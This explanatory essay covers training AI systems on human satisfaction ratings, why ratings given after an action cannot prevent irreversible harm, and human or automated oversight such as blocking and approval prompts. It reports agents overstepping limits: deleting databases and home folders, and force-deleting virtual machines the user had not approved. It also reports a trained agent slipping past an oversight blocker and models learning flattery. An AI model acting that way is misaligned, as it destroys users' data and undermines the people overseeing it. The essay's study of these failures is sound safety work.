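# Training AI on Immediate Human Satisfaction Ratings: Late Feedback and Gaming the Rater

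## How satisfaction ratings become training

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, something scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the textbook version, an engineer writes a formula for the score. The score can also come from a person, called the rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user. The rater presses thumbs up or thumbs down, moves a slider or gives a number of stars, and software turns that into a number. An immediate rating is one given right after an action or reply, before anyone knows its consequences. Meta, OpenAI and the programming software maker Cursor all train on their users' reactions.

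Suppose an assistant has access to a user's email account, and the user types "tell Dana I can't make Thursday". With immediate ratings, the order of events is this:

1. The system acts. It writes a message to Dana and sends it.
2. The action takes effect. Dana now has the message.
3. A person rates it. The user opens the sent folder, finds the message curt and presses thumbs-down.
4. The rating becomes a reward. Software records the press as a number, say −1, where a thumbs-up would count +1 and silence 0.
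5. A training algorithm updates the system. It adjusts the system's internal parameters so that curt messages become slightly less likely when somebody next asks it to cancel something.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same cycle for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. A single rating changes the model very little, but the effect adds up when thousands or millions of ratings favor the same kinds of responses.

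What the update changes is the policy: the rule, learned by the system, that sets how likely it is to take each action in each situation. Faced with the request about Thursday, the assistant's policy might give a 60% chance to sending a message at once, 30% to showing a draft and 10% to asking a question. The reward is the number that training pushes the policy to increase. In one line, training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

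J(π) = E[ r(s, a) ], where a is drawn from π(· | s).

Here s is the situation, a is the action, r is the reward derived from the rating, and E is the average over all the situations that come up. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form, which sums the reward over a whole sequence of actions. The formula has no term for whether Dana understood the message or took offence, so those things count only to the extent that they affect r.

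Somebody also has to choose the reward values, and the choice shapes the system's behaviour. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simple example. Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, which is positive only when p is above 25%. The policy acts with some randomness, and the algorithm strengthens actions that earn more reward and weakens those that earn less. The policy therefore moves towards the 25% threshold without anyone programming it in. (Cursor's real reward is more complicated,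 but the same principle applies.) An email assistant that gains one point for a thumbs-up and loses five for a thumbs-down will learn to send less than one that gains and loses equal amounts.

### What a reward model adds and what it inherits

A person could score every action, but Kaufmann and colleagues list the reasons why this rarely works: it takes too much effort, the system sits idle while it waits for the score, and people find it hard to give consistent numbers. The usual solution is a reward model, a second model that learns to predict people's ratings. People rate a few thousand emails, and the reward model learns from those ratings to score millions more that no person will read. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a policy to score well on human judgements, usually through a reward model.

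In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used a small amount of human feedback to train systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots, tasks that take hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per choice. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices while training the policy against the reward model's current predictions. People judged less than 1% of what the systems did, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

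The link between choices and rewards is a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model. It takes the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

The probability that raters prefer A is 50% if the two rewards are equal and about 73% if A's reward is one point higher. Training the reward model means finding the scores r that make the raters' actual choices most likely.

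Thumbs and hearts need a slightly different method, since there is no second reply to compare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes the method for the Meta AI chatbot, where users can hold down on a reply and give it a heart. The training set held a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label of 1 if the reply got a heart or 0 if it did not. Replies with hearts were so rare that they had to be over-represented to make up 10% of the set. The trained model in effect predicts the chance that a reply will get a heart. A reply that the user hated and one that the user found perfectly adequate are both labeled 0. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that an optional thumbs press tends to mark a very positive or very negative reaction,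 so these ratings provide little information about the middle of the range, where most replies presumably fall.

A reward model can learn only from the preferences its raters express. When OpenAI applied RLHF to its language model GPT-3, it hired about 40 contractors. They wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt to train the reward model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) write that the trained model reflects what one particular group wanted, mainly the contractors and the researchers themselves, and not human values in general. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a test that split them into groups, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72% of the time and those of the others 70% of the time.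 The drop was small, so the models had learned more than personal quirks, though all the contractors had passed the same screening test.

Habits that raters share are a bigger worry than individual quirks, because averaging over more raters does not remove them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that annotators favour longer and more flattering answers. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, finds that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can reward harmful stereotypes.

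A reward model's scores also reflect the language model it was built from. Developers normally start with an existing language model, and some of its leanings survive the training on ratings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data but built from different language models. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom". The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical data, and the difference between the two families persisted. Knowing whose satisfaction a reward model predicts therefore requires knowing which language model it was built from, as well as who the raters were.

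### Four kinds of judgement

People use "human feedback" to mean several different arrangements. The email assistant could learn from any of the four below, which differ in whether Dana has already received the message when someone first judges it.

The simplest method is to have the user rate each action, for example by giving one email a thumbs-down and the next a thumbs-up. The AI has already sent each email by the time the user rates it. For a chatbot, the action is the reply, which takes effect when the user reads it. Such fine-grained ratings are the easiest to learn from but the most tedious to give.

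The rating a behaviour gets can also depend on what the rater saw before it. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without walking on certain squares, and to score every step from −50 to 50. The dog's moves were scripted. In the last round every dog took the same mediocre route, and only its earlier behaviour differed between groups. Raters whose dog had been bad gave the first step of that route an average of about +10, compared with −18 from those whose dog had been mediocre all along and −11 from those whose dog had been good. People were scoring improvement, whereas some earlier methods assume that the score depends on the action alone. One of these is TAMER, which learns to predict a trainer's score for each action. Similarly, a user who has had a month of terrible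 emails may well give a thumbs-up to one that is merely poor.

Rating a whole conversation gives the rater more context, but a single rating does not show which message caused a problem. For example, the assistant might exchange ten messages with Dana to find a new date before the user rates the conversation two stars out of five. Working out which earlier actions a rating should strengthen or weaken is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as each rating covers more actions.

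When users compare two drafts, they give feedback before either is used. The assistant writes two versions, and the user picks one before Dana receives anything. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of this kind from contractors, who ordered candidate answers that had no effect on anyone. Kaufmann and colleagues report that people generally find comparisons easier than scores and make them more consistently, but each choice provides little information. Comparisons are also limited because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to every score would change none of the predictions. A choice between two rude drafts shows which is less rude, but not whether either should be sent.

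However, a comparison can come after the action. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the clips showed what the system had already done. Those actions were harmless because they took place in a simulator.

The last arrangement infers satisfaction from users' behaviour instead of asking them for ratings. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an assistant that drafts emails which the user then corrects. Each correction provides a better text to imitate, evidence that the user prefers the new version, and a penalty that grows with the amount of rewriting. A draft that the user leaves alone gets a penalty of zero. This is usually reasonable, but users may also leave a draft alone because they are in a hurry. Other signals are less closely related to satisfaction. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues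 (2026) tried a model that predicts whether users of the chat characters on Meta's apps will continue a conversation within ten minutes, although people also continue conversations to complain.

Behavioural signals can come before or after an output takes effect, depending on the product. An email draft has no effect until the user sends it, and the Tab suggestions that Jackson and colleagues describe change no code until the programmer accepts them. Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits the files itself. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports measures including whether an edit is still there later and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Both signals come after the agent has changed the code.

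### Why people train on ratings

The oldest argument for ratings is that nobody has to define good behaviour. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but may not be able to demonstrate it or write it as a formula. For example, nearly anyone can recognise a tactful cancellation message, though few could specify one in code. MacGlashan and colleagues cite animal training to show how much simple praise and correction can achieve. Trainers have used them to teach animals to guide the blind and to find mines at sea.

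Ratings are also cheap compared with the alternatives. OpenAI used the contractors' rankings and sample answers to train a model whose answers those contractors preferred to GPT-3's, even though GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters. User reactions cost even less because they come from normal use of a product. Cursor can use them to produce an improved version of Composer as often as every five hours.

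Another reason to train on users' feedback is that users know what they wanted. Ouyang and colleagues concede that their contractors had not written the prompts and could misread what the writers wanted. Misra and colleagues add that users who correct a draft have a reason to get it right, because they need the result, whereas paid comparisons usually require a quality check. Cursor's reason is that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so real reactions supply what a simulated training environment lacks. OpenAI says thumbs data is often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong".

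No single kind of rating has all these advantages. Paid annotators can compare drafts carefully before anyone acts on them, but they are judging on someone else's behalf. Users judge for themselves and cost almost nothing, but their ratings are sparse and skewed towards strong feelings, and they come late in products that act on their own. A developer who wants cheap, plentiful ratings from the people the product serves will mostly get ratings given after the fact.

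A satisfaction rating comes after the action, so it cannot prevent a harmful first action. Training also favours whatever earns good ratings, so it may produce a system that looks good to the rater instead of one that benefits them.

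## Why a rating after the action cannot prevent the first harm

Suppose a user tells the email assistant to "send Dana the numbers", and the folder holds two spreadsheets, one with sales figures and one with everybody's salary. The assistant has never sent either file, so nobody has rated either choice. If it learns what is good only from ratings, it has no reason to prefer one file to the other. The thumbs-down that would teach it to keep salaries private can come only after Dana has the file. The developer could make a thumbs-down worth −1,000 instead of −1, but that would not undo the disclosure.

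The system has no direct evidence about the reward r(s, a) until it has taken action a in situation s and somebody has rated the result. A reward model estimates some of the missing rewards from similar cases. If users have objected to the assistant sharing medical records, the reward model may give a low score to sharing salaries too. But if all the ratings come after the action, the assistant must have already shared somebody's medical records before users could object.

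*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) states that, without prior knowledge, a "model-free" learner will avoid a catastrophic action only if it has already tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the bad result. A model-free learner learns which actions lead to good results without learning how the world works. The paper calls an action catastrophic if the person supervising the system finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For a car learning to drive, hitting a pedestrian would be catastrophic, while driving too slowly would be tolerable.

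This limit hardly matters for most of what an email assistant does. If it sends Dana a curt message, the user apologises to her and the assistant's next message is more polite. The limit matters when an action is irreversible, meaning that no later good behaviour can undo its harm.

### Heaven or Hell

A simple example shows why a better algorithm cannot solve this. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner must choose between two actions, one that leads to high reward forever and one that leads to low reward forever, and has no information about which is which.

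Suppose Heaven gives 1 point per step and Hell gives 0. Someone who knew the right action would collect T points in T steps, while a learner that picks at random collects T/2 on average. The shortfall, which theorists call regret, is therefore T/2, or half a point per step, however long the learner runs. Experience cannot reduce it because the first choice determines every later reward. Adding a third option, to stay put forever for half a point per step, does not help either, because a cautious learner that takes it avoids Hell but misses Heaven and falls short by the same amount. Plaut and colleagues explain that the learner can neither neglect an untried action, which might lead to paradise, nor risk taking it, since it might lead to disaster.

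Learning theory's proofs that trial and error works depend on assumptions that rule out Hell or don't count entering it as a failure. They typically show that average regret per step shrinks towards zero as the learner gains experience. Some assume that the learner is reset to its starting point at regular intervals, as in a video game. Others assume that it can always get from any situation to any other. Still others compare the learner only with what it could still achieve from wherever it has ended up. A learner in Hell meets that standard whatever it does, because every action there is equally bad.

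The focus on averages hides the same assumption. Imagine a system whose total number of mistakes grows with the square root of the number of steps. After a million steps it has made 1,000 mistakes, and after a trillion steps a million, so its error rate has fallen from one in a thousand to one in a million. That is an excellent result if each mistake is a clumsy sentence and a dreadful one if each is a fatal drug dose. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore use a stricter measure. They take the chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step and multiply these chances together:

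P(no catastrophe in T steps) = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

A system that is 99.99% safe at every step has only about a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps unharmed.

Heaven or Hell is a worst case, and it shows only that a learner that knows nothing and has nobody to ask has no guarantee of a good outcome. It doesn't estimate how often real systems will face such a choice. Both papers avoid the problem by letting the learner ask a knowledgeable person before it acts.

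### Blocking compared with penalising

A system that needed to cause one disaster of each kind before learning to avoid it might be acceptable for many purposes. Saunders and colleagues ran the original experiment on whether penalties can achieve even that, using three Atari games.

A program's death in a video game does no real harm, so the researchers chose certain events to treat as catastrophic. In Pong, the agent (the program learning to play) must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. A player can avoid each of these at the last moment, so the person watching had to recognise danger but did not have to be good at the game.

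For the first 4.5 hours of training, one of the researchers acted as the overseer, watching every frame of a slowed-down game and approving, blocking or replacing each action before it took effect. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the overseer sent the game a safe action instead and gave the agent a penalty. The researchers then trained a program called the "Blocker" on these decisions to imitate the overseer, and it took over for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. They set it to block too much rather than too little, because a missed catastrophe is much worse than a needless interruption.

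The comparison agent also received penalties, but nobody stopped it from acting. It resembles a system trained on ratings given after the action, with the advantage that its penalties were prompt and reliable. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward the agent could get in a game, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, the penalty was weaker because the learning algorithm limited every reward to between -1 and 1. The Pong agent also had a head start because an overseer had blocked its catastrophes during the first phase of training.

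Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, blocking cut deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. The penalised agents did far better than agents without oversight, but they never stopped causing catastrophes in any game. In Pong, their catastrophe rate settled at a low level above zero.

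The Pong agent kept returning to the bottom of the screen, where the penalty always outweighed anything it could gain, because it forgot what it had learned. Everything it had learned was stored in one set of numbers, and every update changed them. Once the agent stayed away from the bottom, its recent games contained no penalties to reinforce the avoidance, while updates that improved the rest of its play kept changing the same numbers. Eventually it forgot to avoid the bottom, went back, and had to learn again from a new penalty. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, where "catastrophic" refers to the loss of memory.

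Saunders and colleagues checked this explanation on the blocked agent, whose attempts they could count without letting any succeed. It attempted a catastrophe in about 1.2% of games. To test whether the randomness in its choices was the cause, they removed the randomness and let learning continue, and the rate rose to 7.9%. When they kept the randomness and switched learning off, the rate fell to 0.3%, and with both off it was zero. After the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to the catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 30%.

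The exact rates will not carry over to a modern assistant, because these networks were tiny by today's standards and a developer can keep old bad examples in the training data. The result is still evidence against the common hope that, with ratings, each kind of harm has to happen only once. If a developer continually updates a product on fresh user reactions, the product gets fewer reminders of what to avoid as its behavior improves, just as the Pong agent did.

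In Road Runner, the agent learned to get past an early version of the Blocker. The game has a loophole in which the agent dies at exactly the right moment, repeats part of the first level and earns more points than it would on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote. The Blocker had probably seen few examples like this, and the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training examples and retrained it, which cut deaths by a factor of 20, to the 0.0001 reported above. The agent got past the Blocker without intending to fool it, because it tried many things at random and training strengthened whatever went unblocked and scored well.

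The other difficulty is human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs to judge one action, N is the number of catastrophic attempts the Blocker must see in order to learn, and ρ is the number of actions a person has to watch for each such attempt. In Pong the values were 0.8 seconds, 120 attempts and 166 actions per attempt, which comes to a little over four hours. But ρ was low only because a beginner attempts catastrophes constantly. After the agent had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that careful, they would have needed 110 days of watching to teach the Blocker one very simple rule. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and many ledges to fall from, they estimate at least a year.

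So the time needed goes up as the system gets safer, which makes it hard to supervise a modern assistant this way. Later work has reduced that time by having people look at fewer actions. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent can perform nearly as well as its human mentor while asking for help on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero, provided that lessons carry over between similar situations. OpenAI has taken people out of many of these decisions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern counterpart of the Blocker, in which a separate AI agent approves or denies a coding agent's riskier actions in the user's place.

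### How many harms fit into the delay

The penalised Atari agent at least received its penalty at once, and only one copy of it was playing. A commercial assistant talks to a great many people between one update and the next. Take an invented but realistic example. An assistant has 2 million conversations an hour, it does something harmful in 1 of every 10,000, and its developer updates it every five hours, the fastest cycle that Cursor reports for its coding agent. The number of harms before any correction is

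2,000,000 × 5 × 1/10,000 = 1,000.

Few harmful replies will show up in the ratings. If an assistant gives a thousand harmful replies in five hours and users rate one reply in a thousand, the developer can expect one rating of a harmful reply, with about a 37% chance of getting none. Any such rating will be one of at least 10,000 from the same five hours, and a thumbs-down without a comment looks the same whether the assistant leaked a salary or was slightly long-winded.

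Faster updates help little when users rate so few harmful replies. If the developer could update the model every minute, only three or four harms would occur between updates, but almost none of those minutes would include a rating of a harmful reply. If users rate one harm in a thousand, an average of a thousand harms will occur by the time the first of these ratings comes in, whatever the update schedule. The system then still has to learn from that single rating.

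The example may understate how many angry users would report the harm. Someone whose files have vanished is more likely than average to press the button, and if they are ten times as likely, the developer gets ten reports instead of one. Companies also hear about problems through other channels, and OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 within days of releasing it. However, the example overstates how well ratings reveal harms that users don't notice. A person who receives confident but wrong advice about a medicine may well give it a thumbs-up.

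### Systems that start with knowledge

One objection is that current assistants do not start from nothing. A language model has been trained on many accounts of leaked salaries and deleted databases before anyone rates its first action, so it would very probably hesitate over the salary spreadsheet even if it had never received a negative rating. Saunders and colleagues allow for this by limiting their claim to learners without prior knowledge. They note that chemists know to avoid certain chemicals even if no human has ever been exposed to them, and suggest that a system with a good model of the world could recognise catastrophic actions without trying them.

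This reply defeats the argument in its simplest form, because today's models do not choose blindly between Heaven and Hell. In the example above, knowledge that cut the rate of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million would cut the harms in five hours from 1,000 to ten, though the ratings would still come too late for those ten people.

Practice in simulation also helps, because an agent can delete simulated databases without harming anyone. It works best where the simulation is accurate. A computer is easy to copy, so an agent can learn a good deal about handling files this way. But Saunders and colleagues point out that it is difficult to simulate how people will change their behaviour in response to an AI system, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people. They also doubt that a safe starting point is enough. A system that learns by imitating careful people will begin much more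 safely than one that acts at random, but it can go wrong wherever it departs from their example, and further reinforcement learning, such as training on satisfaction ratings, can bring dangerous behaviour back.

The remaining risk comes from situations the earlier training did not cover. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations unlike any in the laboratory, and that machine learning systems often behave unpredictably when they do. New tools often create such situations, because the effect of a command can depend on the supplier. In 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single command to the company's cloud provider, Railway, removed the database and its backups together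 and caused a 30-hour outage. An agent can know that deleting databases is dangerous without knowing how Railway treats backups. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, deleted almost all the files on the Mac of Matt Shumer, founder of the AI company OthersideAI. Shumer was using the model in a mode that gave it full access to his computer. *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that the files could not be recovered. When Shumer asked what had happened, the model replied that it had noticed the problem and stopped the process, but that many files were already gone. A rating of the result would have come even later, so it could not have prevented the loss.

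OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports" of this kind. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, said the mistake involved $HOME, the name computers use for the folder that holds a user's own files. The model tried to make $HOME refer to a temporary folder for a while, but made an error and deleted the real one (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI calls such deletions extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. Wiping a home folder is one of the best-known blunders in computing, so a lack of general knowledge can hardly explain why the model did it while carrying out a routine step.

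eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a different kind of destructive mistake, which OpenAI had seen internally before the release. A user approved the removal of three named virtual machines (simulated computers on a remote server). When the agent could not find them, it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and force-deleted the workspaces. The user objected, but by then some unsaved work may have been lost. The model had acted on the bad assumption that it may do whatever nobody has expressly forbidden. According to OpenAI's system card, the safety report published with the model, GPT-5.6 goes beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

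These accounts are evidence only about the timing of ratings, because nothing in them suggests that training on satisfaction ratings caused the deletions. A thumbs-down from Shumer might make the next user's files a little safer, but it would come too late to protect his own.

Other users of such agents got their data back because a copy already existed. Bruno Lemos, a developer, lost an entire production database to the same model but had backed it up by hand an hour earlier, as 鹭羽 also reports. In November 2026 a Claude agent told to renumber some pages deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor in Chicago. He recovered them from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Whether a deletion can be undone therefore depends partly on what somebody did beforehand, and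 so does whether it happens at all. Sottiaux found that the home-folder deletions mostly occurred when users had switched on full access and were running Codex without its sandbox, which limits what the agent's commands can touch, and without the automatic review that can refuse a command before it runs.

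## Getting human judgement before the action

The email assistant with two spreadsheets could show the user which one it is about to attach and wait for approval. That takes a few seconds and keeps the salaries private if the user looks. Developers can ask for a judgement before every action, ask only sometimes, or collect judgements before the system goes into use. The less time people spend giving judgements, the more the system relies on a prediction of what they would have said.

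### Approving every action

Coding agents have made this method familiar. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most commands are safe and should be approved. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they can say no when they read what they are asked to approve. To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.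 Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Human approval lets through 86 of every 100 dangerous commands at a catch rate of 13.6%, and 95 at a catch rate of 5%. At the lower rate, it does little more than delay them. It can also do harm if a company gives an agent wider access because a person approves everything it does.

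Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automated check. Its testers also weren't risking their own files. People seem to do better when danger is common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an office agent, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, which described only the next step, the volunteers caught 45% of the unsafe requests and approved the rest.

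People approved fewer unsafe actions when they had better information. In the researchers' main example, an agent asks to send a file called report.csv to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but the agent has filled the file with raw invoice rows, and the user had said to send only summary totals. Unsafe approvals fell to 24.2% when the screen quoted the user's original instruction and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps. A plain log of the same facts lowered the figure to 32.5%, so most of the gain came from having the facts at all. The difference between the two displays could be chance.

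Careful decisions also take longer. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 with the fuller screen. Some users face hundreds of prompts in a session, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), and 200 decisions at 33 seconds each would take an hour and 50 minutes. Many people switch the prompts off instead. Of the 290 reports about agents and users' files that the paper examined, weak user review contributed to 105. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt gave too little information to judge in 31. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

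*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some products that ask people to approve a whole plan instead of each step. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read the plans. But a plan to "use a temporary folder" would not have revealed the mistake with $HOME that wiped users' files.

People can also reduce the number of prompts by setting rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people without software backgrounds, who supervised a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but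 this group blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, they had approved 133 themselves when prompted.

A third group in Yan's experiment left the decisions to a reviewing model, which blocked about as much as the people who approved every action. Human approval did much better here than in Anthropic's results, perhaps because 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone.

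Habit also makes approvals less reliable as training data. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and warn in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A developer who treats every approval as a positive rating would be training the agent to do whatever people approve without thinking.

### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

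If people cannot attend to every action, the system could handle familiar cases itself and ask about the rest. Plaut and colleagues worked out in 2024 when this can succeed. In their model, a learner faces T situations one after another. In each, it either acts on its own or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The learner never finds out how risky its own actions were, so it learns only by asking. Its shortfall is

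R = (mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe for all T steps) − (learner's chance).

The goal is for the shortfall and the share of steps on which the learner asks to both approach zero as T grows.

Asking is useful only if an answer carries over to other situations. The researchers therefore assume local generalisation. If the learner in situation x copies what the mentor did in a similar situation x′, the risk of catastrophe is at most L × (distance between x and x′) higher than if it did what the mentor would do in x, where L is a fixed number. An assistant that has learned not to send salaries to Dana can then infer that it should not send them to Dana's colleague either.

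Even with this assumption, the general result is bleak. If the share of decisions on which a learner asks the mentor shrinks to zero, then in some cases the learner will almost certainly cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the learner find it in the next. Each section is so small that a wrong action in it carries only a tiny risk, but the learner asks about too few sections and guesses in the rest, so the risks add up.

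To see how fast they add up, take a million steps, 1,000 questions, 10,000 sections and L = 1. At least 90% of the sections contain no question. The learner therefore guesses on about 900,000 steps and gets about 450,000 of them wrong. In the proof's construction, a wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly

(1 − 1/40,000)^450,000 ≈ 0.000013,

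or about 1 in 77,000.

The learner can succeed if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn, meaning that it belongs to a known set of candidate policies that an ordinary learner could master if mistakes were harmless. Formally, the set must have a finite "Littlestone dimension", or a finite "VC dimension" together with situations that do not cluster too tightly. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns the set can fit. The mentor in the bleak example breaks this condition because the right answer switches arbitrarily from section to section.

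The successful algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At random moments it asks the mentor what to do and shifts weight away from candidates that would have acted differently. The rest of the time it picks a candidate according to the weights. If the mentor has already chosen that candidate's proposed action in a similar enough situation, the algorithm takes it, and otherwise it asks the mentor. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check keeps each mistake from being very dangerous. Plaut and colleagues proved that the shortfall and the share of questions both go to zero.

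The share of steps on which the learner asks a question may fall very slowly. The theorem's upper limit on that share shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps taken and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the limit after a million steps is 10% if n is 1, 72% if n is 10 and 99.7% if n is 1,000. Language models represent text with thousands of numbers. The limit covers the worst case, so a real system might ask far less often, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will. The 2025 guarantee from Plaut and colleagues, for learners that must also earn a high reward, also weakens steeply as dimensions are added.

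The other assumptions are also hard to meet. A command that deletes a temporary folder can look almost identical to one that deletes a user's home folder, so similar wording does not mean similar risk. The theorem works with any description of the situation in which nearby cases carry similar risks, as long as the learner can measure distances in it. It also needs a mentor who is always available and almost always safe. Plaut and colleagues write that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application altogether. A person who refuses 13.6% of dangerous commands does not qualify. However, the mentor in the model demonstrates an action rather than approving a proposed one, which is harder to do without thinking.

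In robotics, a person often trains a robot arm by taking over whenever it goes wrong. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, tried this on five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. With a standard method, the human intervention rate averaged 54%. They then trained a second system to decide when one of two automated controllers should take over. The human rate fell to 0.77%, and the robot's success rate rose from 84% to 90%. Somebody still had to keep watching so they could override the robot for safety.

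### Rating behaviour that has not happened

People can also rate imaginary behaviour before the system acts. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes one method. The system first uses existing data to learn how its environment responds to actions, which gives it a rough simulator. It then generates imaginary sequences of behaviour, a person labels them, and a reward model learns from the labels. The system acts in the real environment only after this training.

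The method chooses sequences whose labels are likely to be informative. Some are unlike anything the person has labelled, and the reward model is unsure about others. It also shows the person behaviour that the reward model scores very highly. If the person labels that behaviour as dangerous, the label corrects a mistake in the reward model that the agent would otherwise have exploited. The researchers tested the method with simulated users on a simple navigation task and a car-racing game.

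*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent to collect objects in a three-dimensional world, using data supplied entirely by human contractors. The agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

These ratings interrupt nobody's work and put nobody in danger, but they are only as accurate as the simulator. When the coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, Railway removed the backups too. A simulator that omitted this would have shown a deletion that the company could reverse, and a careful rater might have accepted it.

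### Acting on a predicted rating

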